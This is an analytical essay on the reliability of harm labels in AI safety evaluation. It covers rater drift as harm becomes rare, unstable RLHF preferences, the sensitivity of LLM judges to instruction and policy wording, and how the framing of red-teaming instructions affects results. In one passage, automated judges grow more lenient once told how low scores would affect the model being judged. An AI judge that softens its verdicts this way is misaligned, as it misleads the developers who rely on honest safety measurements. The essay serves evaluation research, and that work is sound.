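Not everyone broadens a category when feedback is absent. Lyu and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which fingerprint examiners became more reluctant to declare a match when matches were rare and they received feedback. Without feedback, their judgments did not shift in either direction. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 paper on whether the effect is universal, cites other findings that the effect depends on social context. Its experiment used a standard AI model for sequential learning instead of people. As one category became rare, the model assigned ambiguous examples to the more common category, the opposite of what Levari's students did. This shows that simple learning from a sequence does not always produce the effect, but it is not evidence about when people show it.

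Ordinary harm labeling probably resembles the experiments without feedback, because a developer can't tell raters whether each label is right without already knowing the answer. Raters may therefore start to flag milder cases as serious ones become rare. But some projects correct their raters on a few cases with settled labels, and nobody in these experiments received such partial feedback, so it is hard to predict which way judgments will shift in any particular project.

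Feedback also has a drawback. In both of Lyu's experiments, people who received feedback missed some of the clearest examples, including very blue dots, once such examples were rare. A rater who gets feedback and rarely sees harm might likewise overlook an obvious catastrophe because the previous 200 sessions were fine. For a safety filter, missing a catastrophe could be worse than a few extra false alarms.

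### A safer agent with the same harm rate

Suppose raters judge 1,000 sessions from an old agent and, a year later, 1,000 from its successor. In both batches, they label every clearly harmful session "harmful" and every clearly harmless one "safe". Their labels can change only for borderline sessions, such as those in which the agent deletes a folder and then restores it.

The new agent causes 60% fewer clearly harmful sessions. Raters see so few of these that borderline sessions begin to look worse, and they label 51% of the borderline sessions harmful, up from 33%. The session counts are invented, but those two percentages come from Eckman and colleagues, who found 33% for middling tweets shown after worse ones and 51% for middling tweets shown after milder ones. An 18-point shift is therefore plausible, although rating a short run of tweets differs from a year of labeling.

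| | Old agent | New agent, same threshold | New agent, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful sessions | 120 | 48 | 48 |
| Borderline sessions | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Borderline sessions labeled harmful | 132 | 132 | 204 |
| Clearly harmless sessions | 480 | 552 | 552 |
| Harm rate | 25.2% | 18.0% | 25.2% |

The measured harm rate does not change, though it would have fallen by 7.2 points if the threshold had stayed the same. The developer might conclude that a year of safety work had failed and abandon methods that were working.

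If the raters had received feedback and become stricter about what counts as harm, the error would be in the opposite direction. If they labeled only 15% of borderline sessions harmful, the new agent's harm rate would be 10.8%, and the improvement would look twice as large as it was.

Checking whether raters agree, or hiring more of them, would not reveal this shift, because the raters share it. The same raters could judge some of the old sessions again, mixed in with the new ones. If they now called more of the old borderline sessions harmful, that would reveal the shift.

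The distortion grows with the number of borderline sessions. With 50 of them instead of 400, the same shift in threshold would add only nine harmful labels, or 0.9 points. Agents that rarely do anything clearly harmful may still produce many borderline sessions, so the problem could grow as agents improve.

A developer can also change the mix without changing the agent. To save money, a team might send raters only the sessions that a filter marks as suspicious. Harmful sessions would then be common in the batch, and the dot experiment in which blue became more common suggests that raters would start to let milder ones pass. Another team that labeled a random sample of the same agent's sessions would see mostly harmless work and might flag those milder sessions. Even if both teams used the same instructions and correctly adjusted for how they selected sessions, they could publish different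 harm rates for the agent.

Whether standards should rise as agents get safer may depend on what the ratings are for. Levari and colleagues argue that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Customers choosing between today's agents may be like the shopper, since they want to know which available agent is best. A developer asking whether this year's agent does less damage than last year's is like the officer and needs a fixed standard. If the developer thinks last year's standard was too lenient, raters can apply a stricter written rule to both years' sessions.

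## Whether unstable ratings express a judgment at all

One person who rated replies from AI chatbots gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When a rater's answers vary this much, the instrument may not be distorting a judgment, because the rater may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this problem affects much of the data developers use for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their argument has three steps:

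1. Someone who has a view about a case will give roughly the same answer if the case comes up again later, or in different words that mean the same thing.
2. Many raters' answers change under these conditions.
3. Some of the labels that developers train models on therefore carry little or no information about what raters value.

They conclude that developers should check whether ratings express a view before deciding how to combine them. They don't claim that all ratings fail to express a view, and they expect most people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another.

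Inconsistent ratings can suggest that a rater has no judgment, but consistent ratings don't prove that the rater has one, since someone who labels every session "safe" without reading it is perfectly consistent. A single changed answer doesn't prove that a judgment is missing, because people with firm views also misread lines and move sliders carelessly.

### No view, a new view or a different question

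The political scientist Philip Converse found that on some issues, Americans' answers changed so much over two and four years that they seemed almost random. According to the profile *Philip Converse*, he reasoned that people with real beliefs, even unusual ones, would keep them. In 1970 he called these unstable opinions non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no view on the question. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A labeling form can also force them to, because a rater with no idea whether a deletion was harmful still has to choose an answer to reach the next case.

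Other people form a view only when someone asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviews the evidence for this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12 chance of 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12 chance of 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of 5 chips |

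Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the riskier one about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the riskier one. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely, whereas people choosing a bet focus more on the chances of winning. Economists tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

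These answers are not random. A gambler could choose the safer bet every time and put a higher price on the riskier one every time. Similarly, a rater might always pick session A as worse than session B but always give session B the higher harm score. Repeating either question alone would not reveal the conflict.

Raters can also answer different questions without realizing it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative, comforting or practical to different people. "Harmful" could likewise mean that an action caused damage, that someone intended damage, or that it broke a rule. If each rater sticks to one meaning, they will all look consistent when they see the same cases again. To detect the difference, a developer could ask raters how they understand the word, or test whether the question works differently in different groups. Otherwise the developer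 might mistake a vague question for a conflict of values, and build a model that adapts to each user's values when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement.

### Requests that seem to mean the same thing

The main evidence about harm ratings comes from PLURIHARMS, in which 100 people scored 150 requests from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of requests with similar wording, and it found seven. One researcher read the pairs and decided that three were the same request in different words, while in the other four, one request was more harmful than the other.

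| Pair judged equivalent | Average scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%. One rater scored one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

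The reactor requests may not be equivalent, however. The first asked how to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but the first sounds more like sabotage, while a plant operator might want more power. Someone judging the harm of helping could reasonably consider who is likely to be asking. The 15-point gap between the averages suggests that many raters saw a difference of this kind. Scores of 100 and 0 are much harder to defend, since both requests involve defeating a safety system.

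The way Li and colleagues built the dataset is another reason to doubt that these pairs are equivalent. They kept at most two of the eleven versions of each original request, so two requests with very similar wording are probably versions of the same original. The language model wrote those versions to differ in harm.

The app requests are a better example of instability because their averages are almost the same, even though more than a fifth of raters scored the two very differently. Some raters scored the first request higher and others the second, so the differences canceled out. This shows that individual ratings can be unstable without making the average misleading.

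Even if all three pairs are equivalent, the study can't show that the wording caused the differences. Some raters would probably have changed their scores if they had seen exactly the same request twice, and the study didn't measure how many.

The paper also gives a larger figure, counting 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) as inconsistent because they differed by at least 15 points. This figure includes ratings of the four pairs of requests that the researchers expected people to score differently. By the criteria in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 came from raters who correctly gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score.

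Those four pairs provide some evidence of poor judgment. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), a rater scored the supposedly less harmful request more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. This test only requires that one request be worse than the other, which is easier to establish than equivalence. However, a single researcher decided which was worse.

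Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 participants, who scored two pairs of reworded requests. The average scores shifted by 17.7 points, but the shift was significant for only one pair. They also report that two participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. This is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift, so the survey adds little.

### When people score the same reply twice

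The "Hello" scores come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the chatbots' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score. They were judging quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about harm ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs in which a participant's scores for nearly identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. But participants were rating the replies, which were the same in only 65 of these pairs. The chatbot was also the same in 44 of those 65. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real view that was still forming.

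The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so these cases don't show how common inconsistency is, as the paper acknowledges. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers used the type of content to decide the category, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The paper then presents the fact that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk count as non-attitudes as support for its categories.

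Some of the repeated ratings may come from the same occasion. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the first turn of a conversation, participants saw two replies from the same chatbot and rated both. If the chatbot produced the same text twice, a participant might have scored one copy and ignored the other. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. The person who gave "Hello" three different scores may have had no view about the greeting, or may have seen little point in rating it carefully.

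### Why a lenient rater can look inconsistent

According to the paper, less consistent raters consider requests less harmful. If so, unstable ratings would lower the share of requests judged harmful, and adding more raters would not fix this bias.

To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PLURIHARMS requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children. For each rater, they calculated how much the scores varied within a theme and divided this by how much the rater's scores varied across random sets of requests. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores for one theme varied as much as their scores for unrelated requests. The half of the raters with higher ratios gave scores 13.2 points lower on average than the other half.

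This is quite different from asking whether someone gives the same request the same score twice. The ratio also rises when a rater distinguishes between requests on the same theme, such as a question about gun laws and a request for help smuggling guns. Here are two invented raters who put ten requests in the same order:

| Rater | Scores for five requests about weapons | Scores for five harmless requests | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
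|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85, 90, 95, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10 | 49 | 0.02 |
| Lenient | 10, 20, 40, 70, 100 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10 | 26 | 1.19 |

Even if both raters repeated every score exactly the next day, the lenient one would look far less consistent, only because they spread the weapons requests across the scale while the strict one puts them all near the top. Low scores can therefore make a rater look inconsistent, rather than result from inconsistency. The example doesn't show how much of the 13-point gap arises this way, but the gap is poor evidence that lenient raters lack a view.

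The paper also overstates the effect of developers removing the less consistent raters. According to its abstract, this shifts average scores by more than 13 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

According to the abstract, removing these raters also flips the majority label for 18.6% of requests. The figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and labelled a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) flipped when the simulation used only the more consistent half of raters, and another 11 flipped when it used only the less consistent half. The abstract's 18.6% may be the sum of the two, since 28 is about 18.7% of 150.

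Some flips are unsurprising, because the more consistent half gave higher scores and Li and colleagues had deliberately included many borderline requests. The flips mostly follow from the gap in scores, so they provide little separate evidence that the removed ratings expressed no judgment.

On the same measure, most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their scores for related requests were closer together than their scores for unrelated ones. That would be unlikely if they had moved the slider at random, which is some evidence that their ratings express a judgment.

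### Inattention, noise and swapped choices

A simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases sensibly. Li and colleagues had already excluded eight of 108 participants for failing at least one of three checks. The remaining 100 are therefore unlikely to have been careless throughout, but someone can pass three checks and still misread a few of 150 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency depends on the type of content, but that argument relies partly on the circular PRISM classification.

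Another objection is that statistical models can already allow for raters who are stricter or less reliable than others. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but respond that different causes of inconsistency require different remedies. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no view, but might keep one that depends on the wording and interpret it cautiously. This is a good reason to distinguish the causes. They also claim that the errors systematically lower harm scores, but this point is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how common these problems are in real training data and how much they affect finished models.

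*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold a choice they have just made. Fifty raters repeatedly picked the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. Four times per rater, the explanation page showed the rejected response and described it as the one they had selected. Raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

This result is better evidence that people quickly lose track of their judgments than that they never made them. The page showed only one response, so raters could notice the swap only by remembering which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Some raters who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

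Wu also tested how bad labels affect a reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and then guides the training of a chatbot. Randomly reversing 10% of the labels reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily overlook the problem. Reversing 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected responses. Since a coin flip gives the right answer half the time, this is roughly like replacing 33% or 65% of the labels with coin flips. Reversing labels did much more damage when the two responses were close in quality, which is also when raters are least likely to have a firm preference.

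### The same posts several weeks later

A more direct way to test stability is to show people the same cases again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) did this with hate speech in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 posts as hateful or not, half in German and half in English. Two to eight weeks later, the same people labeled the posts again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. The results cover the 22 people who completed both rounds and labeled every attention check correctly.

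| Comparison | Same label |
|---|---|
| Same person, same language | 72.3% |
| Same person, other language | 76.9% |
| Two different people | 64.2% |
| Majority label in each round | 88.4% |

Overall, people repeated their own label 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49). They agreed with their own earlier labels more often than with other people's, which suggests that the labels partly reflected personal judgments that lasted for weeks. The majority label was even more stable, because many individual changes canceled out.

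People were no less consistent when the language changed. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected them to be, because earlier studies found that people make different moral judgments in a second language and find its swear words less forceful. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. But the comparison shows why the PLURIHARMS analysis needed repeated requests. If Abercrombie and colleagues had tested only translated posts, they might have blamed translation for changes that were at least as common without it.

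Consistency also varied widely, from 20.0% for one person to 91.6% for another. Random answers would be about 50% consistent, so the person at 20.0% was almost certainly not answering at random. They had labeled the clearly hateful posts correctly in both rounds, so they probably had not confused the buttons. They may have applied a much stricter standard in one round than in the other.

The instructions may have contributed to the instability. Raters saw a short definition and two examples, and were otherwise free to use their own judgment. Abercrombie and colleagues mention an earlier project in which closely supervised experts labeled abusive language with a kappa of 0.89 between their first and second labels. People can evidently be much more consistent than these 22 raters were, though supervision may not be the reason, since the tasks and raters also differed.

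### What a changed answer can't settle

Two explanations fit the 74.5% figure equally well. People might have a firm view on 49% of the posts and choose between the two labels at random for the rest. Or they might have a view on every post but choose the wrong label 15% of the time, perhaps because they misread it. A third round of labeling would not separate these explanations, and a fourth would barely do so, because the share of posts that a person labeled the same way all four times would be about 55% under the first explanation and 52% under the second.

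The difference matters because half of the labels would be useless under the first explanation. Under the second, every label would be useful, and a few more raters would correct most of the errors. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Some people may also switch labels because their view, though real, is close to their decision threshold.

Unstable ratings show that one label from one person is weak evidence of what that person would say next month. They are also a good reason not to train a model to match an individual's values from a few ratings. But they can't show that the person had no judgment when they answered. Asking raters to explain their ratings wouldn't settle this either, since many people in Wu's experiment gave reasons for preferring a response they had just rejected.

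## When a language model follows the instructions instead of a person

Developers can avoid tired or inattentive raters by giving the labeling instructions to a language model, but the wording of those instructions can change a model's labels too. Human raters usually also get training and feedback, which they remember. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a case study in reusing guidelines written for people, argues that researchers should add whatever people learn in training to the guidelines, because a model needs all of it in writing.

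### The same instrument on both sides of the check

Checking an automated judge against human labels can miss flaws in the instructions when the judge and the raters follow the same ones. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, human raters and two automated judges received the same definition of harm, which included persistently changing the subject. If that definition is too broad, the raters and the judges will both label too many comments harmful, and their agreement will make the labels look correct.

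A developer can also pass the raters' errors on to a model judge without giving it the raters' instructions. Suppose raters have to fill in a long form after every "harmful" label, so they label borderline sessions "safe". If the developer rewords the judge's instructions until its labels match the raters' labels, the judge will label those sessions "safe" too, even though it never had to fill in the form.

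Good agreement with human labels can also hide a judge's sensitivity to wording. A judge might match the human labels on 90 of 100 cases under each of two wordings but get a different 10 cases wrong each time. Its accuracy would stay at 90%, even though 20 of its verdicts changed.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording instructions changed the judgments of 25 automated judges on 880 items, in tasks that were not about harm. The researchers also repeated each instruction word for word so that they could subtract the changes that occur without rewording. On average, rewording reduced a judge's agreement with itself by 3 to 6 percentage points when the judge checked facts or chose between two texts, and by 18 points when it rated summaries from 1 to 5.

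### Twelve wordings of one instruction

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much wording changes a harm rate. Six models each responded once to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under each of 12 instructions, all of which defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behavior.

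Half of the instructions told the judge to assess each claim in the response separately, and the other half asked for one overall judgment. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. The table shows the harm rate for one of the six models, DeepSeek V3.

| Instruction | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
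|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no role | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall judgment, expert role | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall judgment, no role | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The same responses had a harm rate of 13.3% under one instruction and 37.5% under another. Rewording the instruction caused most of the variation. On average, wording 3 gave a rate 17 points higher than wording 2. Asking for an overall judgment instead of a claim-by-claim one raised the rate by 7 points, and removing the expert role raised it by 2. Across all six models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 points, and the largest gap among three versions of the same instruction averaged 10.8.

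It is unclear why wording 3 produced so many more harmful labels. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter. But DeepSeek's rates of harmful labels were also highest with wording 3 when the instruction assigned no role. One of those instructions began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses", which doesn't sound much stricter than "Evaluate AI model responses".

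The ranking of the models was more stable than their harm rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 instructions, but models with similar rates sometimes changed places. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one instruction (13.8% against 10.1%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). When Zhang repeatedly drew random samples of the requests, the order of these two models depended on the wording in 83.6% of the samples. This figure counts even tiny reversals, so it overstates the practical problem. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's rank as stable, with the lowest harm rate, although its order relative to GPT-4.1 depended on the wording in 51.5% of the samples.

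The instructions mainly affected copyright requests, where the harm rate varied by 39.6 points across the instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. Judges may disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and a definition based on "actionable information" doesn't resolve the question.

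The judge labeled none of the harassment responses harmful under any instruction, probably because the models had refused these requests. Its labels might have changed with the instructions if the responses had been borderline, so this result doesn't show that judgments of harassment are robust.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to what people would say. Human labels would not fully answer that question either, because the raters would also need instructions about paraphrased texts.

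### Rewording a policy for judging agents

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) provide the closest evidence on agents. They had automated judges read records of agents' actions and decide whether each agent had followed a safety policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each new version kept the original's scope, exceptions and strictness.

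The researchers also ran the original policy three times to see how often verdicts changed without any rewording, and they compared a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed with no rewording | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points (not significant) | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
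| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | None | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions affected DeepSeek V3.2 most, changing an extra 9.1% of its verdicts. Every judge reacted far more to the change from strict to lenient, and nearly all the verdicts that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

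GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the test, showed no extra verdict changes after equivalent rewording. The researchers still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent policies. However, three of the five kinds of rewording were equivalent and half of the cases in the main sample were clear, so about 30% of the changes would fall into this category if the model changed verdicts at random. The 31% therefore suggests that the model was inconsistent even on clear cases, but not that the wording caused it. One large model is too few to show that more capable models are generally less sensitive to wording.

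A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass any test of rewording, so it also matters whether verdicts change when the question changes. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked models separately about offensive wording, harmful intent and practical help with causing harm. On a set of chatbot conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the original labels, which combine several kinds of harm, 90% of the time. When asked only about harmful intent, it matched the reference labels 55% of the time. Those reference labels came from another model's scores, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Still, a judge can match a general harm label well without being able to answer a narrower question about intent.

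### Labels that are reliable until the design changes

Developers sometimes test a judge by running it several times on the same cases, but *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Seven models labeled the 3,000 tweets used in the earlier five-version experiment with human raters. Each model labeled the tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. The definitions stayed the same, but the designs varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

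Repeated runs of the same model with the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the same model labeled the tweets under different designs, and agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.54. A developer who only repeated one design would therefore overestimate how stable the labels were.

The share of tweets labeled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. Much of this variation came from the choice of model. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of tweets hate speech and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 points. For hate speech, it raised the share for three models and lowered it for four, so a correction that works for one model could make another model's labels worse.

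These differences make the usual margin of error misleading. With 3,000 tweets, random sampling alone gives a margin of about 1.5 points either way for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Including differences between runs, designs and models widens the margins to 12.8 and 17.7 points. Labeling more tweets under one design would reduce only the sampling error.

Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem, partly because asking raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues also argue that confidence scores don't measure stability across designs, though in their results the scores differed from the actual rate of agreement across designs by only 5 to 6 points on average. The scores differed more from the rate of agreement with the human majority, by 16 points for offensive language and 11 for hate speech. A label given with high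 confidence may therefore stay the same when the design changes and still be one that most people would reject.

### Whether people and models react to the same changes

Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of these tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that models labeled offensive by 2.7 points. Models' labels also varied more across designs than people's did, although the two sets of designs differed.

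Reiter and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers can't use tests on people to predict how a model will react. But the experiment is weak evidence that models react in the opposite direction. People could click one label button and move on, whereas the models had to give an answer for each kind of language. The models' average increase was also not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the variation between models.

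Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and models the same moral dilemmas and found that their answers also differed. In a study with 490 participants, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite action could therefore change a model's decision. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that this bias doesn't involve a change in moral judgment. Holleman reached a similar conclusion about the forbid/allow asymmetry in people. Whether or not the moral judgment changes, a developer who records only the answer gets a different label.

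Models differ in whether they lean toward "yes" or "no". Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. The two answers contradicted each other on 2.1% of the texts for GPT-5 and 7.4% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Across this and three other tasks, Llama models leaned slightly toward "yes" and OpenAI's models slightly toward "no". Switching the judge model could therefore reverse the bias, so asking the question both ways is safer than applying a standard correction for acquiescence.

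In the broadest comparison, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on five wording and format effects known from surveys of people, including acquiescence and the forbid/allow asymmetry. No model reproduced the human pattern for all five, and every model changed its answers in response to some typos or scrambled letters that don't affect people's answers. The models included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old, so current models may handle typos better.

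Judges may also react to information about how developers will use their verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, three automated judges became more lenient when told, in one added sentence, how low scores would affect the model they were judging. A person who knew that a "harmful" label could delay a product might also become more lenient, but the experiment tested only models.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity of models to wording comes from rigid scoring methods, such as marking a correct answer wrong because of its format. When a language model scored the answers instead, its verdicts agreed closely with those of three human raters across 12 versions of the prompt. But that model had a correct answer to compare with, and there is no such answer when a model judges whether an agent's deletion of a folder was harmful. The result is therefore only weak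 evidence that harm labels would hold steady when the wording changes.

### Instructions for finding harmful behavior

Instructions also affect which cases there are to label. In red-teaming, people or models deliberately look for harmful behavior in an AI system. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people and 190 automated. They identified thirteen ways in which the exercises differ:

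- **What the instructions contain:** how specific the risk is, how long the text is, and whether it includes examples or definitions of harm.
- **Who takes part:** their expertise, their role, their incentives, and whether they work at the same time.
- **How the exercise works:** the system under test, the rules of conduct, the time or budget, the format for reports, and the way someone decides whether a response is harmful.

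The researchers then tested some of these differences using language models instead of people. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human participants and adapted them to different risks, making 45 versions. A language model followed each version to look for harmful behavior in five models, including a copy of itself. An automated judge labeled the responses, yielding 20,812 usable results.

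| Feature of the instructions | Harmful responses without it | Harmful responses with it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit definition of harm | 18.7% | 15.1% |
| Examples | 14.4% | 21.7% |

It is too early to conclude that definitions cause people to find less harm. The researchers compared original instructions that had definitions with others that did not, rather than adding or removing definitions at random. With only five originals, other differences between the texts could explain the result. The statistical evidence for an effect of definitions was also weak (*p* = .042).

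Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may make a model more likely to refuse, while an example gives it something to imitate. Examples could well affect people similarly, since people also copy them when writing test questions. The explanation about refusal is less likely to apply to people, and in the earlier experiment with German tweets, a definition had no clear effect on how many tweets people labeled hate speech.

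The researchers varied how precisely the instructions named a risk. The share of harmful responses was 18.3% when the instructions named a broad category, 16.1% for a subcategory and 17.3% for a specific harm. The level of detail that produced the highest share depended on the type of harm. Greater precision reduced the share for physical harm and loss of autonomy, but the most specific instructions produced the highest share for psychological harm.

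Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers publish their red-teaming instructions, or at least describe them if the text could be misused. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether an exercise found few privacy violations because the model rarely produces them or because the instructions never mentioned privacy.

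## Measuring the instrument's share and keeping labels comparable

Developers usually collect labels with only one version of an instrument, so they can't tell how much their harm rate depends on that version. To find out, they need labels from several versions and a way to separate the effect of the version from the effects of the cases and raters.

### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose raters score coding agents' sessions from 0 (harmless) to 100, and each rater follows one of several versions of the instructions. Researchers can treat every score as a sum:

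*score = average + case + rater + version + case × rater + case × version + rater × version + error*

The parts with a multiplication sign are interactions, the effects of particular combinations. In an interaction between case and rater, a rater who once lost her photos might judge deletions harshly and everything else leniently. In an interaction between case and version, instructions that mention deletions might raise the scores of deletion sessions only. The error is whatever remains, such as the effect of a misread line.

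Each part's variance component is the variance (the squared standard deviation) it contributes to the scores. In the invented example below, one rater gives the deletion of 48,000 files a score of 63. The last two columns show the variance of a single score and the variance of the average when 200 raters score 1,000 sessions, with three raters per session and 3,000 scores in total.

| Part | Effect on this score | Variance of a single score | Variance of the average |
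|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 40 | – | – |
| Case | +25 | 400 | 0.40 |
| Rater | −10 | 144 | 0.72 |
| Version | +6 | 25 | 25.00 |
| Case × rater | −5 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Case × version | +4 | 36 | 0.04 |
| Rater × version | 0 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Error | +3 | 196 | 0.07 |
| Total | 63 | 910 | 26.3 |

The version accounts for only 3% of the variance in single scores but 95% of the variance in the average, because all 3,000 scores share its effect, while differences among sessions and raters mostly cancel out. A developer who ignored the version would report a margin of error of about ±2 points instead of about ±10.

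To estimate the version component, the developer can randomly divide raters among several versions and have each group score the same sessions. Suppose four versions, with 200 raters each, give averages of 34, 38, 43 and 45. The variance of these averages is 24.7. Chance differences between the groups of raters would produce a variance of about 0.8 even if the versions had no effect, so the version component is about 24, which is a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Four versions are too few for a precise estimate. If the effects of reasonable versions follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from about 3 to 18 points.

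Without random assignment, a developer might give the old instructions to experienced raters and the new ones to recent hires, and then couldn't tell from the scores whether a difference came from the text or from the people. It is best to give each rater only one version, since someone who has applied a strict definition may keep applying it after switching to a looser one. But the developer then can't separate the rater × version part from the rater part. Separating the case × rater part from the error also requires some raters to score the same session twice.

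Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this approach to labels for training AI. They divide labeling errors into the difficulty of the case, the habits of the rater and the circumstances of the moment, such as tiredness. They also allow raters to have their own stable reading of a case, which need not be an error. They tested the framework on a dataset in which four raters labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained why. Two months later, the same raters judged whether each label and explanation made sense.

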